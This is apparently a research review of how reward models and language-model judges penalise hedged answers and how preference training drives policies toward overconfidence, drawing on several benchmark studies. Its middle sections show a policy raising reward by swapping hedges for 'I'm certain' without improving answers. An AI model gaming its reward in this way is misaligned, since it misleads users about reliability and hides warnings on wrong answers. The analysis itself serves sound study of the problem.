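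These drops have a useful interpretation. Let $g = r(C) - r(I)$ be how far the plain right answer is ahead of the plain wrong one, and let $h = r(C) - r(C+U)$ be what the hedge costs. The plain right answer wins when $g > 0$, and the hedged right answer wins when $g > h$. As long as the hedge costs something, the drop is the share of questions with

$$0 < g \le h$$

Hedging a correct answer can lower its reward score enough that a wrong answer outranks it. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B scored the correct answer higher on 58.7% of questions before the hedge was added. Hedging reversed the ranking on 30.6% of all questions, or just over half of those it had ranked correctly. For Skywork-Llama-8B, then the best model on the leaderboard, hedging reversed 37% of the correct rankings.

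### Does the penalty depend on whether the answer looks right?

Even a reward model that can't identify the capital of Vanuatu could give hedges a higher score on the questions where it is unreliable. Fein and colleagues split their questions by whether a reward model had scored the plain right answer above the plain wrong one, which allows a rough check of this.

On the questions that the four newer models ranked correctly, the plain right answer beat its hedged version 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, as it should with a good reward model. On the questions they ranked incorrectly, the plain version should have lost more often, but it still won 79% to 100% of the time, except with AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged version won 76.5% of comparisons.

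The penalty on hedging was usually somewhat smaller for incorrectly ranked questions than for correctly ranked ones, and it wasn't larger in any combination of model and dataset. But in most cases the difference is far too small to turn the penalty into a reward for hedging.

The structure of a reward model makes a blanket penalty on hedging easy to learn. The language model inside it turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If adding a hedge moves the list in roughly the same direction on every question, a weight against that direction takes off roughly the same number of points every time. Fein and colleagues found evidence of such a direction with a simple linear classifier, trained on these lists to separate hedged answers from plain ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hedged answer above a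 random plain one, ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five reward models. After they removed the single direction the classifier used, a new classifier's AUC was only 0.52 to 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50.

### What else the hedge template changes

The template adds seven words as well as doubt, and the newer reward models can penalise length. Fein and colleagues asked a language model to expand correct maths solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared both versions with an incorrect solution of ordinary length. The four newer models were 7.5 to 25 points less accurate with the longer version. The hedge adds far fewer words, but when the answer is one word, it nearly triples the length of the response, as the expansion did.

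If length were behind the hedge penalty, though, the models that punish long solutions most should also punish hedges most. Among the four newer models the pattern runs nearly the other way:

| Reward model | Drop from a longer solution | Drop from a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13.9 | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 11.8 | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 27.1 |

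The same models tend to score longer responses higher on RewardBench 2, so they don't penalize length everywhere. I suspect length accounts for at most a small part of the hedge penalty, but four models are too few to be sure. A better control would add seven words that express no doubt, such as "To respond to the question you asked, the answer is Port Vila."

Fein and colleagues used a single template, so their test also can't show how the penalty varies with the strength of the hedge. Their phrase, "I'm not entirely sure", expresses a good deal of doubt. In Zhou and colleagues' study of how people read such phrases, participants relied on the imaginary assistant 8% of the time after "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's", 44% after "I think it's" and 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's". Policies could use the milder phrases much more often, and Fein and colleagues' test doesn't measure the penalty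 for them separately.

The answers were also very short. In a one-sentence answer about a capital city, the hedge is most of the text. A real assistant might write four paragraphs and express doubt about only one date, and the penalty for that could be much smaller, or larger if the date is the main thing the user wanted. The maths problems are also unusual, because a person would normally expect some working before "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42". Those results may reflect how reward models score unexplained guesses more than how they score careful uncertainty.

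The finding that reward models score emphatic answers lower than plain ones still rests on Zhou and colleagues' probe of one old reward model, because Fein and colleagues didn't test strengtheners. The evidence that reward models penalize hedges is much better. It covers five reward models and holds the answer fixed, and the penalty appears with both right and wrong answers.

### High and low stated confidence

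A confidence score beside an answer might work like a hedge or a strengthener. Leng and colleagues tested such scores on ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy trained with DPO. A DPO-trained policy can act as a reward model through the log-ratio of its probabilities to those of the starting policy.

They used pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, the earlier version of the benchmark above. For three of the four conditions, they added a system prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then put a line such as "Confidence: 8" after each response. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3.

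| Condition | Responses compared | A good reward model would favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Chosen against rejected, no scores | Chosen | Both models mostly favoured the chosen response |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen with a low score against rejected with a high score | Chosen | The rejected response won much more often than before |
| Same chosen response | High score against low score | High score | Both models consistently favoured the high score |
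| Same rejected response | High score against low score | Low score | Both models consistently favoured the high score |

The third row would be good behaviour by itself, since a good response deserves high confidence. The fault is in the fourth row, where a bad response scored higher because a single line had a bigger number, although nothing else had changed. The reversed condition shows that the effect can be comparable in size to real differences in quality, which are usually large in this benchmark.

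For the DPO model, the result also has a direct meaning in terms of what training did. Its reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. When two texts share the same response $y$ and differ only in the score at the end, the probability of the response cancels, and the gap between their rewards is

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{high}\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{high}\mid x,y)} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{low}\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{low}\mid x,y)}\right]$$

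A positive gap means that, compared with the starting model, DPO raised the odds of writing the high number rather than the low one after that response.

The experiment doesn't show where this preference comes from. Leng and colleagues note that the datasets used to train reward models generally have no prompts that ask for a confidence score or responses that give one. So labellers probably never compared "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2", and the preference must have carried over from something else. It may come from a liking for confident wording, or from ordinary text in which a high number near a piece of work is a good mark, as in a product review or a school report.

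The benchmark's pairs cover chat and safety as well as reasoning, so a rejected response may be rude, unsafe or badly organised without being false. It's also unclear what "Confidence: 9" should mean after a poem or a refusal. The result shows a preference for high confidence scores on worse responses, but it's less direct evidence about wrong answers to factual questions.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test using questions with clear right and wrong answers. They replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because they had found that some reward models give higher scores to particular numbers on a scale. For each question, they first checked whether the reward model gave the right answer the highest score. Then they added each of the three confidence levels to the right answer and recorded which version scored best. Finally, they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how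 closely the highest-scoring level tracked whether the reward model had got the question right. This correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Reward model | Correlation | Drop from a hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 22.6 |
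| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 27.1 |

Even the best correlation is modest, but a low correlation doesn't by itself show that a reward model prefers high confidence. A reward model that always favoured "medium", or picked levels at random, would also show no useful relationship between confidence and success. One that got every answer right and always favoured "high" would be ideal, yet its correlation would be undefined because neither confidence nor success varied. The figures show that the confidence level these reward models favour is only weakly related to whether they can answer the question. Leng and colleagues' test is better evidence of whether they prefer high or low confidence.

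The last column is a reason to treat hedging and stated confidence separately. Skywork-Llama-8B has the highest correlation of the five models but the second-largest penalty on hedges. The OpenAssistant model has the smallest penalty on hedges and no correlation. If both measurements reflected a general preference for confidence, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the other.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, name confidence as one of the superficial attributes that reward models can favour, along with length and agreement with the user. On a test set they built from human comparisons in which style conflicts with quality, five unmodified reward models chose the human-preferred response 20% to 51% of the time. This shows that superficial features can badly mislead a reward model, but not how much confidence contributes, because the main results give only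 overall accuracy, with no separate figure for hedges or stated confidence.

### Why a reward model can penalise hedges when raters don't

These results don't show that raters strongly dislike hedges. Raters who care only about accuracy could teach a reward model to penalise hedges, because hedged answers are wrong more often. Among the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected from models in 2023, 53% of those with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges and the 25% expected from guessing.

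Suppose, then, that raters know every answer and choose purely on correctness. They see one emphatic and one hedged answer to the same question, pick the right one if only one is right, and toss a coin otherwise. If emphatic answers are right with probability $p_E$ and hedged ones with probability $p_H$, the emphatic answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_E - p_H}{2}$$

With $p_E = 0.53$ and $p_H = 0.32$, this win rate is 60.5%. A reward model that couldn't judge the content would fit it with a score gap of $\log(0.605/0.395)$, or about 0.43, in favour of emphasis. That's more than three times the gap implied by the real preference counts, even though these imaginary raters have no opinion about tone. If the policy initially wrote both versions equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would write the emphatic version about 71 times as often as the hedged one.

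This calculation probably overstates the effect. Models hedge more on hard questions, and the 53% and 32% pool easy and hard questions together. A reward model learns from answers to the same question, so it can use only whatever difference in accuracy remains between emphatic and hedged answers to that question, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. The answers also came from models given prompts that mostly asked them to express how certain they were, and none of the reward models above were trained on those answers.

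Refusals are another possible source. The two most common hedges in Zhou and colleagues' collection were "I'm not sure", with 2,338 uses, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", with 1,931. A text that opens with the second phrase may well give no answer, and raters have good reason to reject it when the other text answers the question. A reward model trained on enough of these choices could learn to penalize the opening phrase, and then also penalize "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila", which does answer the question.

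Neither explanation accounts for all the test results. If hedges mattered only as a clue to whether an answer was correct, they should matter less to reward models that can already distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the OpenAssistant model, which was at chance on these questions, had the smallest penalty for hedging, and the more accurate models had penalties two to three times as large. Nor can the clue to correctness easily explain why newer models almost always gave wrong maths answers lower scores when they were hedged. It seems more likely that these models learned a simple rule against wording that expresses doubt, and accuracy, refusals and raters' tastes could all have contributed to it.

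### Predicting quality and setting incentives

Even if the clue were perfectly reliable, it would make a bad reward, because a reward model's score is used in two ways. While developers are training the reward model, the score predicts which of two existing answers people will prefer. Once they start training the policy, the same score rewards it for writing one answer rather than another.

Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, 20% of outputs contained a strengthener and 14% a hedge. By their figures, a thousand outputs would include 200 emphatic answers, of which 106 are right, and 140 hedged ones, of which about 45 are right. A reward model that based its scores only on these rates would give every emphatic answer 0.53 and every hedged one 0.32. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated as predictions of whether these 340 answers are right.

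Now let a policy train on those scores. It can raise its reward on any of the 140 hedged answers by replacing "I'm not sure, but I think" with "I'm certain", and the answer underneath need not change. Once it has done so everywhere, all 340 answers are emphatic:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic answers | 200 | 340 |
| Hedged answers | 140 | 0 |
| Right answers, of 340 | 151 | 151 |
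| Average reward | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy of emphatic answers | 53% | 44% |

The average reward has risen by a fifth, but no answer has improved, and users no longer see warnings on 95 wrong answers. The prediction failed because the hedge was a result of the answer's weakness, so removing the hedge did not make the answer better.

The condition for hedging to raise the expected reward, $(1-p)\,b > p\,a$, gives the same result. A hedged answer scores 0.21 lower than an emphatic one whether it is right or wrong, so hedging loses $a = 0.21$ on a right answer and gains $b = -0.21$ on a wrong one. The condition becomes $-0.21 > 0$, which is false for every $p$, so even a policy with a 5% chance of being right would get more reward on average by saying it is certain.

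Hedging can raise the reward only if $b$ is positive, meaning that the reward model scores a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. In 19 of the 20 cells in Fein and colleagues' results, the hedged wrong answer scored lower. If $b$ remains negative, making $a$ smaller would slow the disappearance of hedges, but it would still give the policy no reason to hedge when it is likely to be wrong.

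Scoring facts more accurately wouldn't be enough either. If a reward model gave every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, whatever the wording, $a$ and $b$ would both be zero. The policy would no longer gain by dropping hedges, which is an improvement, but it wouldn't gain by adding them where they belong. To encourage the policy to express doubt where it's warranted, the score has to depend on how well the confidence of the wording matches the correctness of the answer.

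Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure how well they rank responses. Skywork-Llama-8B picked the best response on 89.4% of RewardBench 2, but on the maths problems it scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one 0.7% of the time. Most pairs of responses differ in ways that matter more than a hedge, so a reward model can rank them well and still reward a policy for removing every sign of doubt.

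Collecting new comparisons after training would fix part of the problem. Once the policy uses "I'm certain" in every answer, the phrase no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so a reward model would not learn to favour it from the new data. But the new data would contain hardly any hedged answers, so the old penalty on them could remain.

The prediction remains useful when the policy doesn't train on it. A developer might sample one emphatic and one hedged answer from a fixed model and keep whichever scores higher. If emphatic answers to that question are more often correct, as they usually are, favouring them will give users more correct answers. Users will also see fewer warnings, including on questions where both samples were wrong.

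## How language model judges treat hedged answers

Instead of using a trained reward model, developers can prompt a general language model to grade answers, then use its verdicts to compare chat assistants, label preference data or reward a policy. This language model judge gives its verdict as text, and its prompt can state the grading criteria. A developer can tell it to check only whether "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila" names the right capital. A judge that follows such instructions could avoid the reward models' penalty on hedges.

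### Grading one answer and choosing between two

A language model judge can grade a single answer, often by checking whether it agrees with a reference answer. It can also choose between two answers to the same question, which is called pairwise judging.

A toy model shows why wording can matter more in a choice. Suppose the judge forms an impression $v$ of how correct an answer is, and a hedge lowers that impression by a small amount $h$. In single grading, the judge accepts the answer if the impression is above some threshold $t$. The hedge then changes the verdict only when

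$$t < v \le t + h$$

An answer that plainly matches the reference scores far above the threshold, so the hedge makes no difference. In pairwise judging, the judge compares the hedged answer's value minus a hedging penalty, $v_1 - h$, with the other answer's value, $v_2$. If both answers name Port Vila, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equal and the hedged answer loses, however small $h$ is. If the other answer names Luganville and the judge identifies it as wrong, $v_1 - v_2$ is probably much larger than $h$, so the hedged answer still wins.

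*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) cites a related argument by Jeong and colleagues (2025) that pairwise comparison amplifies a judge's biases because it encourages the judge to rely on noticeable but superficial differences.

### The EMBER benchmark

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test both kinds of judging. Its question-answering part has 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o added a strengthener to one copy of each answer and a hedge to another, and the researchers corrected the roughly 2% that came out badly. They then gave the judge the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and told it to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether that version was correct.

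The other part has 823 instructions, such as converting five seconds to milliseconds. For each instruction, GPT-4o wrote a correct response and a subtly wrong one, then made hedged and emphatic versions of both. With three versions of each response, there are nine possible pairings. The judge had to pick the correct response without a reference answer, and its prompt did not allow ties. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any bias toward the response shown first.

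The markers come from a catalogue that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues made from chat models' output. They are its 20 most common hedges and 20 most common strengtheners, sampled in proportion to how often the models used them. Some of these hedges do more than lower the stated certainty. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know" sound like refusals, and "seems unlikely" could contradict the answer it accompanies. These three phrases make up about 21% of the sampled hedges, so a judge may sometimes mark down a hedged answer because it misreads the answer, not because of the tone.

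Lee and colleagues report both accuracy and a verdict switch rate, the share of items on which adding markers changes the verdict in either direction. Accuracy alone can hide such changes. When both responses in a pair had hedges, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose by only 1.9 points, but 22.1% of its verdicts switched, 10.1% from right to wrong and 12.0% from wrong to right.

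The next table shows how hedging affected the judging of correct answers. The left half shows single-grading results for GPT-4's correct answers, and the right half shows how often the judge picked the correct response over a wrong one in plain wording.

| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, hedged | Picked, plain | Picked, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
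| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured answers with markers in single grading, but their main results seem to swap its figures for correct and incorrect answers. The figures above are based on their separate results for each source of questions, and they show that GPT-4-turbo penalised hedges like every other judge.

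Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they were hedged, even though its prompt contained the reference answer. It also rejected 87.2% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged, compared with 46.8% when they were plain. The hedge made the judge much more likely to reply "No" whether the answer was right or wrong, so a benchmark that counted only wrong answers would misleadingly record a large improvement.

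Lee and colleagues conclude that larger judges are more robust. Their results support this for the two Llama models and for pairwise comparisons generally, but not for the GPT models in single grading, where GPT-4o lost 19 points and the older GPT-3.5-turbo lost about 5. The loss also depends a lot on the text being graded. GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on New Bing's correct answers.

The toy model doesn't explain GPT-4o's results very well. GPT-4o had the reference answer in single grading, so a small penalty should rarely have mattered, yet it lost far more there than in pairwise judging. It may have treated some of the hedged answers as refusals. A judge could read "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it's Port Vila" as a refusal and reply "No" in single grading. In pairwise judging it has to choose one response, so it may still choose the one with the right content. Separate results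 for each hedge would test this explanation.

Emphatic wording also made the judges less likely to pick a response, though the effect was smaller than that of hedging. All five judges picked a hedged correct response slightly more often when the wrong one was emphatic than when it was plain (90.3% against 88.3% for GPT-4o). Like the old OpenAssistant reward model, they favored plain wording most, then emphatic, then hedged. Awkward English may again be part of the reason, since one of EMBER's emphatic responses reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds."

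### Prompts that warn the judge

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge about the problem. Lee and colleagues added a sentence to Llama-3-70B's prompt, warning that epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving. In a separate test they had the judge reason step by step before its verdict. These are the points of accuracy that a hedge on the correct answer cost under each prompt:

| Prompt | Single grading | Pairwise judging |
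|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With a warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

Lee and colleagues say that both methods make the judge more robust. That fits the pairwise results, where reasoning more than halved the loss. But in single grading of correct answers, the warning didn't help and reasoning more than quadrupled the loss. Without a reference, the judge has to work out for itself which of two responses is right, and reasoning may help it do so. When a reference already gives the answer, reasoning may only give the judge more opportunity to treat the hedge as a fault.

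### A stronger model that hedges

The pairs in EMBER always contain one right response and one wrong one. To get closer to how people compare real assistants, Lee and colleagues also paired outputs from GPT-4o with outputs from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, so that both, one or neither could be right. Llama-3-70B, the judge, preferred GPT-4o's outputs 58.6% of the time when neither model's outputs had markers, and 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's outputs.

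Hedging therefore reversed at least 35.8% of the preferences, about twice the 16.5-point loss for the same judge on EMBER's own pairs. The toy model predicts a larger effect on real outputs because two of them are often about equally good, and a small penalty is then enough to change which one the judge prefers.

If hedging reduces the chance of winning by the same amount for every output, GPT-4o's win rate falls below 50% once it hedges $8.6/35.8$, or about 24%, of its outputs. A ranking based on this judge would then put the weaker model first. An assistant that hedged only where it was likely to be wrong would see a smaller drop, since it would have lost many of those comparisons anyway.

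### Why people could ignore the hedges

Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the question-answering items to nine people. Three saw the plain versions, three the emphatic ones and three the hedged ones. The groups' verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% of the time, respectively.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on how judges rationalise their verdicts, cites this work as showing that language models penalise uncertainty and humans do not. That is a broad claim to base on nine people. Each version received only 300 verdicts, so the 0.3-point difference is a single verdict. A penalty as large as Llama-3-8B's would almost certainly have been visible, but one of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed. The three people who saw hedged answers also agreed with one another somewhat less than those who saw plain answers (0.68 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect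 agreement).

This result is compatible with the preference data, in which hedges are more common in rejected texts, because the two groups of people had different tasks. Lee and colleagues asked people whether an answer matched a reference on the screen. Someone doing this task can see that "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila" matches "Port Vila", and has no reason to care about the hedge. Someone labelling preference data picks the answer they like better, usually without a reference. The same person could mark the hedged answer correct and still prefer the plain one, either because it's shorter and more useful or because they don't know the right answer and go by tone. The preference in the data was also small, so a fairly weak taste for plain answers would be enough to produce it.

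The judges' results look worse because EMBER's prompts asked them only for correctness, in both pairwise and single grading, whereas a rater who prefers a plain answer is doing what the task asks. Nobody has compared the judges with people on the pairwise task. Lee and colleagues left out that comparison because some of the instructions depend on knowledge that varies from person to person.

### When the penalty vanished after repairs

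Datta and Baitalik expected to find EMBER's penalty for hedging in other languages. They wrote short factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and put every answer into an assertive and a hedged template in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). GPT-4o-mini judged every answer using a reference answer.

In a pilot, the judge accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers and only 60% of the correct hedged ones. When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that several Hindi hedge templates were so unnatural or ambiguous that a judge could reasonably have misunderstood them. They simplified the templates, added automatic checks and expanded the set from five questions to 320, or 5,120 answers. The judge then accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

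The researchers attribute most of the pilot's penalty to the templates. The pilot was also small, with 20 correct answers in each style, so the two percentages represent 19 and 12 accepted answers. The repaired benchmark has new questions as well as new wording, so we can't tell exactly how much of the change came from the repairs. Its results do show that GPT-4o-mini can ignore a hedge when grading one answer at a time.

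Datta and Baitalik's result doesn't overturn EMBER's, because their hedges are milder and their questions are very easy to grade. They use phrases such as "I think" and "probably", while EMBER's hedges include phrases that sound like refusals. The judge got only ten of their 5,120 verdicts wrong, and seven of those came from one item that counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon. A small penalty for hedging would not change the verdict on answers that are so clearly right or wrong.

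The choice between two answers was a different matter. Here the judge could declare a tie:

| Pair | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge that had accepted almost every hedged answer when grading answers one at a time never picked a hedged answer over an equally correct assertive one. It also almost never picked an assertive wrong answer over a hedged correct one. Datta and Baitalik therefore describe assertiveness as a tie-breaker. The toy model predicts this pattern when $h$ is small and the reference makes the gap between right and wrong answers very large.

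A tie-breaker can still be a strong training signal. Suppose a developer trained a reward model on the judge's verdicts on the correct pairs. Even if all four ties counted as wins for the hedged answer, the Bradley–Terry gap that fits 1,276 wins to 4 would be $\log 319$, or about 5.8. That is close to the gap between plain and hedged answers in the OpenAssistant reward model. Many of the pairs would be of this kind on questions that the policy usually gets right.

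The judge declared a tie in 89% of the pairs with two wrong answers, which suggests that more than a simple preference for assertive language is involved. Datta and Baitalik point out that a short assertive answer looks more like the reference answer. This resemblance may lead a judge choosing the "more correct" answer to pick the assertive one when both are correct, but not when both are wrong, since neither then matches the reference. If this explanation is right, the judge is comparing formats as well as facts, and the preference might be much weaker in a long reply or a conversation. However, the assertive answer still won 116 of the 146 wrong pairs that weren't ties, so the match with the reference probably isn't the whole explanation.

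These results come from one judge model using one prompt to grade short factual answers, with the reference answer supplied. Datta and Baitalik present the work as a case study, and they had not yet compared the judge's assessments with human ones.

### Scores without a reference answer

Developers often want models to judge answers for which there is no reference answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) studied one such case by testing seven language models as job interviewers. They wrote a good answer to each of 100 common interview questions, used GPT-4o to add hedges such as "I think" and "it seems", and checked by hand that the content stayed the same. On a five-point scale, the models gave confident answers an average of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, apparently because it divides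 the gap by the hedged score. All seven models scored the hedged answers lower, and candidates who gave them were less likely to advance.

The models' explanations cited missing detail as a fault in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones, although the two sets had the same content. Kharchenko and colleagues take the similar counts as a sign that the amount of detail was the same and style made the difference.

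An employer may want to hear how sure a candidate is, so the lower interview scores are less clearly mistakes than the rejection of a hedged "Port Vila" on a factual question. But the penalty is large for hedges this mild, and Datta and Baitalik found no penalty for similar phrases when the judge had a reference answer. A five-point scale also lets a judge lower a score for tone, whereas tone can change a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" only when the answer is near the threshold.

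### Newer judges and reasoning models

The most useful test of newer judges is JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. (They are not the team behind the trivia game.) It covers twelve biases and tests assertiveness with 351 pairs of responses. The pairs come from a large set of human preferences and have no reference answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each pair to make the better response less assertive and the worse one more assertive, while changing the content as little as it could. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

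| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs | Correct verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.2% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 85.2% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 88.6% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.5% | 35.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 80.1% | 43.8% |
| Prometheus-7B | 64.1% | 68.4% |

The general-purpose models from 2025 flipped far less often than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the effect seems to shrink as these models improve. But being able to pick the better response doesn't by itself prevent flipping. Selene-1-Mini, which was trained specifically for judging, was more accurate than Qwen3-8B on the original pairs but flipped more than twice as often. The other models trained for judging also flipped often, at rates from 26% to 68%.

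Zhou, Huang and colleagues credit strong reasoning with making judges more robust, but there is little evidence of this for assertiveness. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, flipped its verdicts slightly less often than the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The differences are only a handful of verdicts, since even DeepSeek-R1's 11.6% represents only about 36 flips. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that the same model resists bias better with its thinking mode on. That is a cleaner comparison, but the biases tested include position and length rather than hedging. In EMBER's test, step-by-step reasoning helped when judges compared pairs of answers and hurt when they graded single answers.

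The low flip rates may also be slight underestimates. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every pair again, and the benchmark kept only the pairs on which Gemini still agreed with the human preference. This filter was meant to remove pairs whose real quality had changed, but it would also have removed any pair in which the assertive wording misled Gemini, and those are probably the pairs most likely to mislead other strong judges. The benchmark left out 149 of the original 500 pairs.

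Some flips probably have nothing to do with assertiveness, because rewriting both responses can change a close verdict for other reasons. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so much of its switching wasn't in the direction of the bias. The test also can't separate a penalty on hedges from a bonus for emphasis, because each pair has a less assertive good response and a more assertive bad one. EMBER's judges penalised both kinds of marker, so the two changes could have worked against each other.

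It is harder to establish whether a reference answer protects a judge, because no test here varies only whether the judge sees one. With a reference and easy factual questions, GPT-4o-mini preferred an assertive wrong answer to a hedged right one in 0.16% of pairs. GPT-4o is more capable, but without a reference, on EMBER's instructions, hedging the right response turned 5.3% of its verdicts from right to wrong. This would be expected if a reference widens the gap between right and wrong answers, but the two tests also differ in their questions, their hedges and whether the judge can declare a tie. A fair comparison would show each judge the same pairs with and without the reference. It would also use current models, since the newest judges in these tests date from 2025.

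## How preference training turns the bias into overconfidence

Reward models and language model judges tend to score an answer lower when it contains a hedge. A policy trained on those scores can stop hedging almost entirely, even if raters only slightly preferred answers without hedges.

### What a 55% preference does to hedging

Suppose 55% of raters choose "The capital is Port Vila" over "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila". The Bradley–Terry gap that fits this vote is small:

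$$\log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Suppose also that the starting policy hedges 30% of its answers, so the odds of a hedge are 30 to 70. The optimal policy divides those odds by $\exp(0.20/\beta)$:

| $\beta$ | Odds of a hedge divided by | Share of answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 5.4% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 520 million | About one in a billion |

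Leng and colleagues started their training runs with $\beta$ at 0.01 for one model and 0.05 for another, so the lower values in the table are realistic. The resulting shares are still only illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that every answer comes in just two wordings, that the gap is the same on every question, that the reward keeps the scale of the Bradley–Terry fit, and that training reaches the exact optimum.

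The gap in this example also takes no account of whether the answer is right. Take 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and suppose the starting policy hedges sensibly: on 20% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. With $\beta = 0.05$, the counts change like this:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, hedged | 120 | 3 |
| Wrong, hedged | 180 | 6 |
| Right, plain | 480 | 597 |
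| Wrong, plain | 220 | 394 |
| Accuracy of plain answers | 69% | 60% |

Preference training cuts the odds of a hedge by a factor of 55 on both right and wrong answers. The nine remaining hedges are still good warnings, since six of them are on wrong answers, but users now get no warning on 394 of the 400 errors. Before training, plain answers were right 69% of the time and hedged answers 40%. Afterwards, almost every answer is plain, so a plain answer is about as likely to be right as any answer from this model.

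### Hedges before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues looked for this change in two pre-2024 model families. They compared three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, including a pretrained model, a supervised model also trained on example answers, and a model trained with RLHF. They also compared Meta's pretrained LLaMA-2 models with the chat versions. All the models answered the same multiple-choice questions under the same set of prompts. The pretrained and supervised models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models generally did the reverse.

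The OpenAssistant reward model scored plain answers highest, emphatic answers lower, and hedged answers far lower still, so a policy trained on such scores should drop strengtheners as well as hedges when it can answer plainly. The models probably kept their strengtheners because 40 of the 49 prompts asked them to express how certain they were, which ruled out plain answers and left emphatic ones as the higher-scoring option. When the prompt was just the question, at most 5% of answers contained any marker, as a preference for plain wording would produce. This is only a consistency check, because OpenAI and Meta trained their models with their own reward models.

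The GPT-3 comparison is more useful because it separates RLHF from the supervised stage before it. The LLaMA-2 comparison covers both stages, so it can't show which caused the change. There are exceptions to the overall pattern: the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, used more hedges than strengtheners even though Meta trained it with RLHF. Claude Instant also used more hedges, and Claude 2 used the two about equally. Hosking and colleagues' preliminary evidence on assertiveness is consistent with the overall pattern.

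### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Controlled training runs provide evidence that preference training raises stated confidence. Leng and colleagues first compared published preference-trained models with the supervised versions they came from, asking each for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every answer. The supervised versions used a fairly wide range of scores, while the preference-trained models mostly gave scores near the top. This was true whether the developers had used DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

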